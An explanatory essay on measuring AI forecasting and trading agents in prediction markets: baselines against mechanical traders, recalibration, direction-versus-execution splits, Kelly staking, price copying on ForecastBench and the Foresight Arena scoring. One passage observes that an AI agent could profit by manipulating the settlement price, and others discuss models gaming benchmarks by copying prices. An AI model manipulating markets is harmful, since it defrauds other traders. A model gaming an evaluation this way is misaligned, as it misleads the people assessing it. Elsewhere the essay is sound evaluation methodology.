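An evaluator can run mechanical traders alongside the agent. One might always buy No, another might always buy the side that costs more than 50 cents, and a third might pick a side at random. They should bet in the same markets as the agent, at the same times, with the same stakes and costs. If the agent can choose its markets, the evaluator should also run these traders in every market the agent could have entered, because avoiding bad markets may be part of its skill. The evaluator should choose the traders' rules before seeing the results, since the best of 20 rules will probably look good by luck.

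Comparing total profits shows whether the agent did better than a simple rule, but in the example it would hide the informed agent's knowledge. To measure that knowledge, the evaluator can group earlier contracts by price and type of market, calculate how often Yes won in each group, and use that frequency as the baseline forecast. In the example, this recalibration turns a price of 0.05 into a forecast of 0.03. The agent's Brier advantage is 0.000575 over the original price but 0.000175 over the recalibrated price, so about 70% of its apparent advantage came from the general bias and about 30% from what it knew beyond the bias.

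The earlier contracts must have settled before the test begins, or the baseline would contain information that no forecaster had. They also need to be fairly recent because the biases change. Observed frequencies are safer than a straight line, since the line for all categories in the table above would turn a one-cent price into a negative probability.

Groups can't be too small either. Even with 1,000 independent events priced at five cents, a 3% win rate has a standard error of about half a percentage point, which corresponds to 11 percentage points of return.

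The evaluator can correct profit in a similar way by taking each bet's return and subtracting the average return on earlier contracts with the same price and side. The informed agent's longshots lost 10%, but the average five-cent Yes contract lost 40%. Its No bets gained 3.7%, compared with 2.1% for the average 95-cent No contract. After the correction, the agent is ahead by about 16 cents per dollar, while a trader that always buys No has a corrected return of zero.

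This corrected return measures how well the agent chose among contracts at similar prices. It doesn't penalize the agent for buying longshots, so an evaluator should also report the comparison against mechanical traders.

### Whether noticing a bias is a forecasting skill

The developer of an agent that mostly buys No could object that the correction takes away credit the agent deserves. Knowing that most dramatic things don't happen is a large part of forecasting. If Yes contracts priced at 46 cents pay out 37% of the time, a forecaster who says 37% is more accurate than the market, however simple its reasoning. If a model had worked out from its own trading record that Yes was overpriced, that would be evidence that it can learn from experience.

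But a thousand profitable No bets may all come from the same discovery. They give little reason to expect good forecasts in broad-based markets, where Yes is hardly overpriced. An agent built on a recent model could also have learned to bet on No from its training data rather than working it out itself, since the research on Kalshi's longshots has been public since 2025 and the headline of Edelstein's article recommends doing so.

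A more impressive agent would know when the rule doesn't apply. It might buy No on celebrity appearances but recognize that a cheap Yes contract on a military strike was underpriced. Recalibrating by type of market gives the agent credit for recognizing such exceptions but not for knowing the average bias of each type. Profit before recalibration still matters to someone who only wants to make money, even if it came from a well-known bias.

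## Separating trading skill from forecasting skill

An agent can make money by getting good prices even if its forecasts are no better than anyone else's. In *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (2026), Joshua Della Vedova studied 222 million Polymarket trades and found that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

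### Direction and execution

Della Vedova's explanation is that the automated traders bought earlier and at better prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, which reproduces the abstract and several passages of the paper, gives his example of two traders who both back the winner. One pays 50 cents and makes 50 cents, while the other waits until the contract costs 85 cents and makes 15. A trader who always pays 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even.

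He therefore splits returns into direction (did the trader pick the right side?) and execution (did the trader get a good price?). A split like this needs a comparison price. If x is the payout, c the price paid and m the comparison price, the profit on a contract is

x − c = (x − m) + (m − c)

where the first bracket measures direction and the second measures execution. Suppose m is the average price of all trades in the market, weighted by size, and it comes to 65 cents. Both traders then score 35 cents for direction. The early buyer scores +15 cents for execution and the late buyer scores −20.

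Both scores depend heavily on the choice of m. If the average had been 70 cents, both traders would have scored five cents less for direction and five cents more for execution on the same trades. An error in m raises one score and lowers the other, so accurate traders can wrongly seem to execute badly. Della Vedova reports that the volume-weighted average, the conventional choice, creates a spurious negative correlation between the two scores and makes execution skill look only a fifth as persistent as it is. He finds that direction and execution are nearly unrelated, sharing less than 1% of their variance among human traders.

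Timing is harder to classify. If the comparison price m is a lifetime average, buying before the price rises counts as good execution, even though the trader may have bought early because they knew something. If m is instead the midpoint at the moment of purchase, say 51 cents, the early buyer scores 49 cents for direction and one cent for execution. Quantpedia attributes roughly 70% of the automated traders' advantage to timing, because they bought more than eight days before resolution on average, compared with about three days for casual traders. Only the remaining 30%, from spreads and better order placement, is clearly execution.

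In Della Vedova's favor, no group of traders picked winners more often than prices implied, so the automated traders showed no skill at picking sides. But a win rate counts a $5 trade and a $50,000 trade equally, so it could miss the skill of a trader who was right on the large ones. The retail traders' 51.3% win rate isn't evidence of forecasting skill, because it doesn't account for the prices they paid.

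The "automated" label is also approximate. LeCompte's *Prediction Versus Execution* gives the definition as more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, which covered 73,935 of about two million accounts. This could include a busy person and would exclude an AI agent that places two bets a day. An account that loses its money early is also unlikely to reach 1,000 trades, so the definition partly selects for success. Even so, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, applied the same definition to trading since the beginning of 2025 and found that most of these accounts lost money. Their combined profit was $131 million, mostly from 823 accounts.

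Della Vedova repeated the analysis on 14.1 million stock-option contracts. Direction and execution were separable there too, but the more accurate traders made more money, so it is risky to generalize from Polymarket to other markets.

### Earning money from posted offers

A trader who buys both Yes and No in the same market is right exactly half the time. The maker from the first section, who paid 97 cents for such a pair, would have a 50% win rate and a certain profit of three cents. An accuracy of 49.9% is therefore about what to expect from accounts that mostly post offers on both sides.

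Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and also found that successful traders mostly posted offers, while unsuccessful ones mostly accepted them. But poor execution may explain only a minority of losses. According to a blog essay on the paper, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), roughly one in five losing traders had the direction right. If that figure is correct, most of the others were wrong about the event as well.

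Makers need some protection against better-informed traders. Bartlett and O'Hara compared Kalshi's broad-based markets with its single-name markets, where takers are more likely to know something. Spreads were only slightly wider in the single-name markets, but makers earned twice as much per contract. The extra money came from takers who bought too much Yes. A maker can therefore profit from a pricing bias as well as from the spread, and an evaluator should separate the two before crediting an agent with skill at setting prices.

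### Arbitrage between inconsistent prices

Arbitrage means buying a set of contracts for less than the set is certain to pay. Suppose three candidates are running for an office, exactly one of them will win, and Yes contracts on them cost 45, 33 and 18 cents. A trader who buys all three pays 96 cents and receives a dollar. The trader makes 4 cents whoever wins, with a win rate of one in three because only one of the contracts pays out.

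At Polymarket's current fee rate for elections, the three purchases cost about 3.1 cents in fees, which leaves a profit of 0.9 cents. The trader also has to buy all three before any price changes. If a fourth candidate can enter the race, the profit isn't certain.

Some inconsistencies involve separate markets. Suppose traders will pay 40 cents for a contract that Bitcoin reaches a certain price by June, while the same contract for December costs 37 cents. The December contract must be worth at least as much, since anything that happens by June has also happened by December. A trader can buy Yes for December at 37 cents and No for June at 60 cents, for a total of 97 cents. Together they pay at least a dollar, or two dollars if Bitcoin first reaches the price between the two dates.

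*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), usually cited for its estimate of about $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket, stresses that arbitrage requires speed and the ability to interpret scattered information about related markets. A language model could be good at the interpretation, because it could read thousands of market rules and notice when one outcome implies another. That would be a useful skill in logic and reading, but the agent could use it without having any opinion about Bitcoin.

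### Being first to published news

Prices take time to react to news, and some markets stay open after the answer is public. ACDC reports that high-frequency traders on Polymarket exploit the period between an event and the market's official close, alongside a growing number of AI bots that trade on news. If a match has ended in a Yes outcome but Yes still costs 95 cents, a bot that reads the final score can make five cents, a return of more than 5%, within minutes.

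The Brier advantage doesn't remove this problem. A bot that forecasts 0.99 after the match has a squared error of 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 for the stale price.

An evaluator can instead record the midpoint again after a delay, such as ten minutes, and split the profit into more parts. Suppose an agent buys Yes at 41 cents when the midpoint is 40. Ten minutes later the midpoint is 60, and the event eventually happens. The agent's 59-cent profit consists of

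- −1 cent from the price it paid relative to the midpoint,
- +20 cents from the price change in the first ten minutes, and
- +40 cents from everything after that.

If the agent was only faster than other traders, the last part should average about zero over many trades, because anyone who bought ten minutes later could have earned it. The ten-minute delay is arbitrary, so it's worth trying several. A large purchase can also raise the price by itself and make the agent look fast.

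Copying other traders is a real-world version of this test. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tried to reproduce the trades of Polymarket's most successful accounts, both in simulation and with real orders, and found that copying them wasn't reliably profitable. If the original profits had come from forecasting events several days away, a follower who bought slightly later should have kept much of the gain. The failure suggests that speed and prices mattered, although luck on the part of the original traders could also explain it.

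Other traders profit without forecasting because they already know the outcome or can control it. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir identified more than 210,000 suspicious bets on Polymarket between February 2024 and February 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. The bets won nearly 70% of the time and earned an estimated $143 million. Bitcoin Magazine's *Traders Took $8.2 Million From Polymarket's Five-Minute Bitcoin Bets, Study Found* describes traders who profited by moving the Bitcoin price that settled their contracts. An AI agent that discovered this tactic would have an excellent trading record, and its forecasts would be accurate because it had moved the price itself.

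### One set of forecasts under five trading rules

The clearest way to measure the effect of trading decisions is to keep the forecasts fixed. Wang and colleagues did this by replaying Raven-Agent's Polymarket decisions under five trading rules, with the same markets, times, prices and probabilities for each rule. In the table, the edge is the gap between the forecast and the price, and the last column shows how much the return changes when any single trade is removed.

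| Trading rule | Trades | Staked | Return | 95% interval | Return without any one trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 on every forecast with a positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% | −13.6% to −9.1% |
| The same trades, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% | −58.0% to −51.6% |
| $10 where the edge exceeds five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% | −12.8% to −7.4% |
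| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% | −8.5% to −2.4% |
| The filtered trades, at a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% | +12.7% to +19.0% |

The filters reject trades with old market data, low confidence, too few contracts on offer or too much money already on the same event. The 16 trades they removed had lost $42 on $160, or 26%. Removing them raised the return at fixed stakes by six percentage points, but the intervals with and without the filters overlap almost completely.

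Stake size made more difference. The same 42 trades lost 4.7% at $10 each and gained 15.9% at quarter Kelly. One possible reason is that, for the same edge, Kelly staking puts more money on expensive contracts. With an edge of ten points, the stake is six times as large at a price of 85 cents as at ten cents. If the agent's cheap contracts did badly, as cheap contracts often do, Kelly staking would have improved its return without any improvement in its forecasts.

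There is a 71-point gap between the worst rule and the best one, which differ in both their filters and their stakes. Wang and colleagues didn't test quarter Kelly on the unfiltered trades or proportional stakes on the filtered ones, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from the filters and how much from the stakes.

The intervals are also probably too narrow, because Wang and colleagues calculated them by resampling trades as though each were independent. On one day in March 2026, the agent's three main recommendations were to bet against oil reaching $100, against Bitcoin falling to $65,000 and against Benjamin Netanyahu leaving office by June 30. A quiet month would have helped all three bets. Removing one trade at a time shows that no single bet produced the profit, but it doesn't show whether a shared assumption did. Some positions also hadn't settled, so the returns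 partly reflect market prices on the day of the evaluation.

A larger replay added 90 trades from an earlier version of the agent. The combined 132 trades returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. Wang and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the replay tests neither the filters nor the Kelly stakes, which were supposed to produce the profit. The earlier archive contains only trades that the agent had selected, and the replay staked $10 on each.

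### The same comparison with 94,453 forecasts

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, using 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm. One of their trading rules buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. As in the earlier algebra, its profit comes partly from accuracy and partly from the forecast's distance from the price.

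The table shows the return per dollar spent for five of the leading entries. The letters mark different prompts. The returns in the last two columns are calculated from the differences that Gu and colleagues publish.

| Model | Part from accuracy | Part from distance | Total, proportional rule | Larger stakes on smaller gaps | Full Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% | −0.3% | −100% |
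| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% | −4.6% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% | −1.8% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% | −1.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6% | +22.9% | +7.3% | +0.3% | −100% |

Bets based on Claude Fable 5's forecasts gained 29%, lost 5% or lost everything, depending on the betting rule. Full Kelly betting ruined four of the five entries and multiplied the fifth's money by more than 13. GPT-5.5 (B) was less accurate than the market but made a profit under the proportional rule, because the part of its profit that came from the distance between its forecasts and the market prices was twice as large as the penalty for inaccuracy.

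These are selected successes, and Gu and colleagues say that most of the 18 models had negative returns. The simulation assumed that purchases never moved the price. Gu and colleagues also extend the earlier result to events with more than two outcomes, proving that any forecaster with a positive Brier advantage still profits on average if enough contracts are on offer.

The proportional rule did well here and very badly in the Raven-Agent replay. One difference is that Wang and colleagues made the dollar stake proportional to the gap, while Gu and colleagues made the number of contracts proportional to it. For the same gap, Wang and colleagues' rule buys eight times as many contracts at 10 cents as at 80 cents. Raven-Agent was also often wrong when it disagreed most with the market, so any rule that put most of the money on those forecasts would have lost money.

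Gu and colleagues also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after winning 50.9% of its trades. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%. Every two hours, the agent adjusted its positions to match the latest gap between its forecast and the price, so it could profit whenever the price moved toward its forecast. According to the paper's theory, this strategy works if the forecast is closer to the next market price than the current price is. The profit may therefore show skill at predicting other traders rather than events.

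### Training a model to be right more often

If trading skill and forecasting skill are separate, improving one might damage the other. Jang, Kim and Zhang report a case of this in *The Losing Winner* (2025). They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer over many attempts, to train an agent to predict which side would win. A fixed rule then turned its predictions into trades. The training raised accuracy but worsened the trading return, and the most accurate agent lost 14.8%, according to Wang and colleagues.

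A reward for picking winners can easily have this effect. Suppose one contract costs 90 cents and has an 88% chance of paying $1, and another costs 20 cents and has a 30% chance. Buying the first is right 88% of the time but loses about 2% on average, while buying the second is wrong 70% of the time but gains 50% on average. A model rewarded only for being right learns to call Yes on the first and No on the second, because its reward doesn't depend on the prices. It isn't clear that this happened to Jang, Kim and Zhang's agent, but the example shows why accuracy at picking winners is a poor training target for a trader.

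The result also doesn't mean that better forecasts lead to worse trading, because accuracy here means the share of correct yes-or-no calls. That measure ignores the difference between a forecast of 0.51 and one of 0.99. Training on the Brier score would take that difference into account.

### Changing the forecasts and the rule one at a time

An account balance can't separate the two skills. Suppose the true chance is 60% in every market, and the price is 55 cents in half of the markets and 65 cents in the other half. Two forecasters each say 50% half the time and 70% the other half. Forecaster A's errors are unrelated to the market's. Forecaster B exaggerates the market's errors, saying 50% when the price is 55 cents and 70% when it is 65. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.25, slightly worse than the market's 0.2425.

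One trading rule is to buy one contract on the favored side in every market. A more selective rule is to do so only when the forecast differs from the price by at least ten points. The average profits per market, before costs, are as follows.

| | Bets in every market | Bets only on gaps of ten points or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 0¢ | +2.5¢ |
| Forecaster B | −5¢ | 0¢ |

An agent that combined A's forecasts with the first rule would break even, and so would one that combined B's forecasts with the second. Their balances would look the same, although the first agent has more useful forecasts and the second has a better rule. A's profit under the selective rule also shows how a forecaster can make money while being less accurate than the market. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) applied this idea by training models to make errors unrelated to the market's,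 and obtained positive returns.

An evaluator can fill in a table like this for real agents:

1. Ask each agent for a probability in every market, including those it would skip, and save the order book at the same moment.
2. Keep one agent's forecasts fixed and apply several trading rules, including the agent's own. The differences between the results measure the rules.
3. Keep one rule fixed and apply it to the forecasts of several agents, along with simple baselines such as the recalibrated price. The differences now measure the forecasts, as that rule values them.
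4. Run every combination, because a good rule for one forecaster may be a bad rule for another.

As with the mechanical traders in the previous section, the evaluator should choose the rules before seeing the outcomes. When calculating confidence intervals, resampling whole events is safer than resampling single trades, because ten bets on the price of oil may all settle on the same news.

Another useful baseline is a shuffled forecaster. The evaluator randomly reassigns the agent's disagreements with the price among markets with similar prices. The shuffled forecaster then places bets of about the same size at about the same prices, but without using what the agent knows about each market. If it earns as much as the agent, the agent's profit probably came from the trading rule or from a general pricing bias.

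Profit doesn't measure accuracy even when every forecaster uses the same trading rule. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters with identical Brier scores, all worse than the market's. The forecasters differed in how far their forecasts were from the market price and in when they were wrong. Under the proportional rule, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%. When the same four types were more accurate than the market, their gains ranged from 38% to 49%.

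This procedure also can't reconstruct profits from posted offers or arbitrage, because no forecast produced them. If an agent's real trading earned much more than every rule that used its forecasts, the difference came from those sources, from speed or from luck. The evaluator can narrow down the source by labeling each trade as a posted offer, an accepted offer or part of an arbitrage set.

### Why beating the typical trader is a low bar

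Developers may want to compare an agent's profit with that of people on the same exchange. As in Prediction Arena, an agent could beat most of these people by not trading. Of 2.4 million Polymarket accounts active between November 2022 and March 2026, 69% lost money, according to Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less*, which summarizes the study by Akey and colleagues.

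Kalshi's election markets show how much traders' returns vary with how often they trade. Crane and Strumpf grouped traders by number of trades and divided each group's after-fee profit by the total amount it traded.

| Trades made | Share of users | Share of trading volume | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
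| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

About 70% of users made ten trades or fewer. An agent that lost 5% of the money it traded would have done better than those users did as a group. Many of them may not have been trying to make money. Crane and Strumpf compare a single trade to a vote, and a supporter who puts $20 on a favorite candidate may be happy to lose it.

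The most active 0.2% are a much harder comparison. They accounted for nearly four fifths of the volume, and Crane and Strumpf found that the trades that moved prices most came overwhelmingly from this group. When an agent's forecast differs from the market price, it therefore differs mostly from these traders' views, not the typical user's. They earned only 1.5% on the amount they traded, but that could be a large return on capital for accounts that buy and sell all day.

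Profits on Polymarket are just as concentrated. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all gains. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* describes this group as the top 1% of all users, but it is smaller. If 31% of accounts made money, the group contains about 7,400 accounts, or 0.3% of the total.

Averages and percentiles across trading accounts can both mislead. Almost half of the two million accounts in the analysis by Silverman and colleagues had gained or lost less than $10, so an agent could reach a high percentile with a tiny profit. One person can also own several accounts, so an account that lost money may belong to someone who made a profit overall.

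It is hard to identify skilled human traders to compare an agent with. A study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025 classified only 3.14% of them as skilled winners, according to Digital Today. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well in one month were only modestly more likely to do well later, and they warn that even this modest effect may come from which traders stayed in the sample.

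## Separating an agent's own information from the market price

A model can get an excellent Brier score on prediction-market questions by repeating the market price. In 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on the market questions in ForecastBench, whose organizers put a recent market price in each prompt. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecasts and the prices was half a percentage point.

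### Why copying the price earns nothing

Price copying means submitting the market price, or something close to it, as one's own forecast. A forecaster that does this gets the market's Brier score but has no reason to bet.

The best argument for scoring forecasters by profit is that it gives no credit for copying the market price. Under a raw Brier score, a forecaster that copies the price gets full credit for the traders' work.

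The argument doesn't work in reverse, because an agent with excellent judgement can also earn nothing. Suppose an agent never sees a market price, but its own research leads it to a 60% chance for every event that traders price at 60 cents, and likewise at every other price. It would make no money, exactly like the copier. Yet it would be far more useful, because it could also forecast events that no market covers. (An agent that matches the market's Brier score but disagrees on individual questions is in a better position. Under the proportional rule, it makes money before costs.)

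A tie with the market is therefore hard to interpret. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports that in July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions and found that neither did better. The newspaper took this to mean that AI lacks the judgement to see where a market is wrong. But the system reportedly relied on market trackers, so the tie may be weak evidence about its judgement either way.

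Profit also shrinks as other traders improve. If an agent correctly gives an event a 70% chance when the price is 60 cents, its expected profit is ten cents per contract before costs. If other traders start using equally good models and the price rises to 68 cents, the expected profit falls to two cents, which is less than Kalshi's fee plus half of a two-cent spread. The agent's expected Brier score is still 0.21, but its expected Brier advantage over the market price falls from 0.01 to 0.0004. A model that made less money in 2026 than its predecessor made in 2025 may therefore still be the better forecaster.

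### Forecasts with and without the price

In Prophet Arena's main results, every model saw Kalshi's prices, so GPT-5's Brier score of 0.184 may partly reflect those prices. To test how much the prices mattered, Yang and colleagues had the models forecast 100 randomly chosen events from the benchmark under four conditions: with news and market data, with market data alone, with news alone, and with neither.

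Averaged across models, forecasts were best with both news and market data and worst with neither. Market data alone was only slightly worse than the combination, so news added little to the average score once a model had the price, though it did make forecast quality more consistent. News also seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and in at least one case it made a forecast worse.

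Most models gave probabilities close to the market prices they were shown, but less extreme. In markets that resolved Yes, Llama 4 Scout rarely forecast near 100% even when the price was that high, while GPT-5 and Grok-4 followed the price more closely.

This cautious kind of copying can lose money under the one-dollar rule. If the price is 0.95 and a model forecasts 0.90, the rule buys No at about five cents. If the price is 0.05 and the model forecasts 0.10, the rule buys Yes at about the same price. A model that pulls every price toward 50% therefore always buys the cheaper side, and cheap contracts on Kalshi have tended to be overpriced. Some of the losses in Prophet Arena may have come from pulling forecasts toward 50% rather than from misjudging the events.

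Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran a similar test on a system they had built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They used 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and blocked the largest markets' websites so that the system couldn't look up prices by itself.

| What the model received | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither price nor search | 0.116 |
| Price, no search | 0.103 |
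| Search, no price | 0.085 |
| Price and search | 0.075 |
| *The market price itself* | 0.096 |

The model did worse than copying the price would have when it had the price but no search, but it beat the market when it could search and didn't have the price. Search mattered more here than news did in Prophet Arena, perhaps because the system chose its own queries and could follow up on what it found, whereas Prophet Arena's models all received the same search results.

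But the events had already happened, so a search could return an article that revealed the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results did so. The system was also less accurate than the market price on a harder test of 322 heavily traded markets, each forecast on five dates. Its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the price.

Models do much worse when they have only the question. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without prices, news or search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, the share that resolved Yes, would have scored 0.216. The larger of two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 scored 0.210, which is statistically indistinguishable from that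 constant forecast. The smaller version did worse, at 0.234.

Li and colleagues call these questions "post-cutoff", meaning that the models' training data ended before the answers were known. But according to their table, three of the four Claude models had training data from after June 2025, which could have included some of the answers. This probably didn't help them much, since the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score. Li and colleagues didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so the results show that the models had some information about these events but not whether traders already had it.

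*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares the average forecast of several models with Manifold's prices on 208 questions. The models had no news from after their training ended, and the prices are from August 2025, when the last of the models finished training. The average forecast's Brier score was about twice the market's.

### ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026

ForecastBench takes its market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its main leaderboard lets developers use search, extra training or combinations of models, and it supplies a market price from about ten days before forecasts are due.

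The leaderboard reports a Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results, describes 100% as perfect and 50% as an uninformed guess. Dominus used the published forecasts and scoring code to calculate a copier's score. These are the figures for market questions around August 11, 2026.

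| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copying the older price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

The bottom two rows come from runs on the same questions. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models scored barely better than a forecaster who always predicts 50%. Adding the price to the prompt raised their scores by about 16 points, but they still scored below a forecaster who simply copies the price. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt.

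Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price, while none was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price the forecasters were shown, but the test used the price on the due date, which was about ten days newer. Some of the 442 may have been no worse than a copy of the older price.

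Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Cassi's Brier advantage was 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention in July because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard.

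Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is even less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which says the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Cassi answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

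Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system that is good at finding temperature records could do well on such a question without the judgement that market questions are supposed to test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the example is fair.

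The index also can't track progress. Although the superforecasters' forecasts never changed, their score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a Brier score of about 0.039 for the superforecasters on market questions, which matches an index of 80.3. Their unadjusted Brier score on the resolved questions is 0.083.

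### How Foresight Arena scores forecasts against the price

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed Foresight Arena to measure the Brier advantage directly. Agents give probabilities instead of trading. Each round covers about seven heavily traded Polymarket questions, and the benchmark compares the agents' errors with those of the market price.

Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecasts with a secret random number, runs them through a one-way function, and posts the resulting code on a public blockchain. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code, so other agents can't copy them. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number. Anyone can then run the function again and check that the code matches, which proves that the agent didn't change its forecasts after posting the code.

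The benchmark records Polymarket's midpoint price at the deadline and takes outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's contracts. In the example from the first section, with a price of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.80, the Brier advantage is 0.12 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the squared errors are 0.36 for the price and 0.64 for the forecast, so the advantage is −0.28. An agent that copies the market price scores zero in both cases.

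An agent that copies the price imperfectly scores slightly below zero. If the price is right and the agent adds random errors of about five percentage points, its average Brier advantage is −0.05², or −0.0025.

In their April 2026 paper, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present a leaderboard that comes entirely from a computer simulation. The model names on it are placeholders for imaginary forecasters, so the Brier advantage of 0.0049 listed for claude-opus-4-5 isn't a result for Claude. The introduction attributes the numbers to the live system, but the results section makes clear that they are simulated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say they will report live results in a later version.

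Publishing forecasts this way prevents an agent from rewriting its record. But anybody with a blockchain address can register, so a developer can enter 20 agents and advertise the best one.

### Splitting the Brier advantage into resolution and reliability

The Brier score rewards both resolution and calibration, so an agent can score better than the market price through either one. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the two.

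Group the forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose group k contains a share wₖ of all forecasts, each with probability pₖ, and that a fraction oₖ of its events happen. By the same algebra as in the proof that the Brier score is proper, the average squared error in the group is

(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Let o be the fraction of all events that happen. The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) across the groups equals o(1 − o) minus the average of (oₖ − o)². Substituting this in gives

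B = o(1 − o) + Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)²

The o(1 − o) term is called uncertainty, and depends only on the questions. The next term is the reliability error, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The last is resolution, which grows as the groups' outcomes differ more from the overall average. The agent and the price face the same questions, so uncertainty cancels when one subtracts their Brier scores:

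Brier advantage = (agent's resolution − price's resolution) + (price's reliability error − agent's reliability error)

The formula is meaningful only with many forecasts. The example above has one event, which happened, so uncertainty and resolution are both zero. The whole advantage of 0.12 therefore counts as reliability, although nobody can judge calibration from one event.

Suppose instead that the market prices 100 events at 0.60. Half of them really have a 70% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the price is right on average but doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The table compares four forecasters, assuming that events happen exactly as often as these chances imply. Profit is for one contract on the favored side, before costs.

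| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier advantage | Profit per event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 0.60 for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | No bet |
| Informed | 0.70 for the likelier half, 0.50 for the rest | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 | +0.01 | +10¢ |
| Informed but overconfident | 0.80 for the likelier half, 0.40 for the rest | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0 | +10¢ |
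| Uninformed | 0.80 for a random half, 0.40 for the rest | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0¢ |

The overconfident forecaster and the copier have the same Brier score and the same Brier advantage, but only the overconfident forecaster has information that the market price doesn't already reflect. Both the split and the profit show this difference. Moving the forecasts toward the price can fix this kind of overconfident forecaster, but no adjustment would make the copier useful.

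The split is less exact with real data. Models rarely repeat the same probability, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov sort forecasts into ten ranges, and chance differences between the ranges then count as resolution. In their simulation, a forecaster that picked numbers at random had a resolution of 0.009 after about 350 forecasts. The claude-opus-4-5 entry had a resolution only 0.007 higher than the market's.

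### Hiding the price, scoring against it, or testing what the forecast adds

Hiding the market price is the only way to distinguish an agent that copies it from one that would have reached the same forecasts by itself. When both can see the price, their forecasts are identical, so no scoring formula can separate them. ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models that work without prices or tools, but its organizers told Dominus that they plan to retire that leaderboard.

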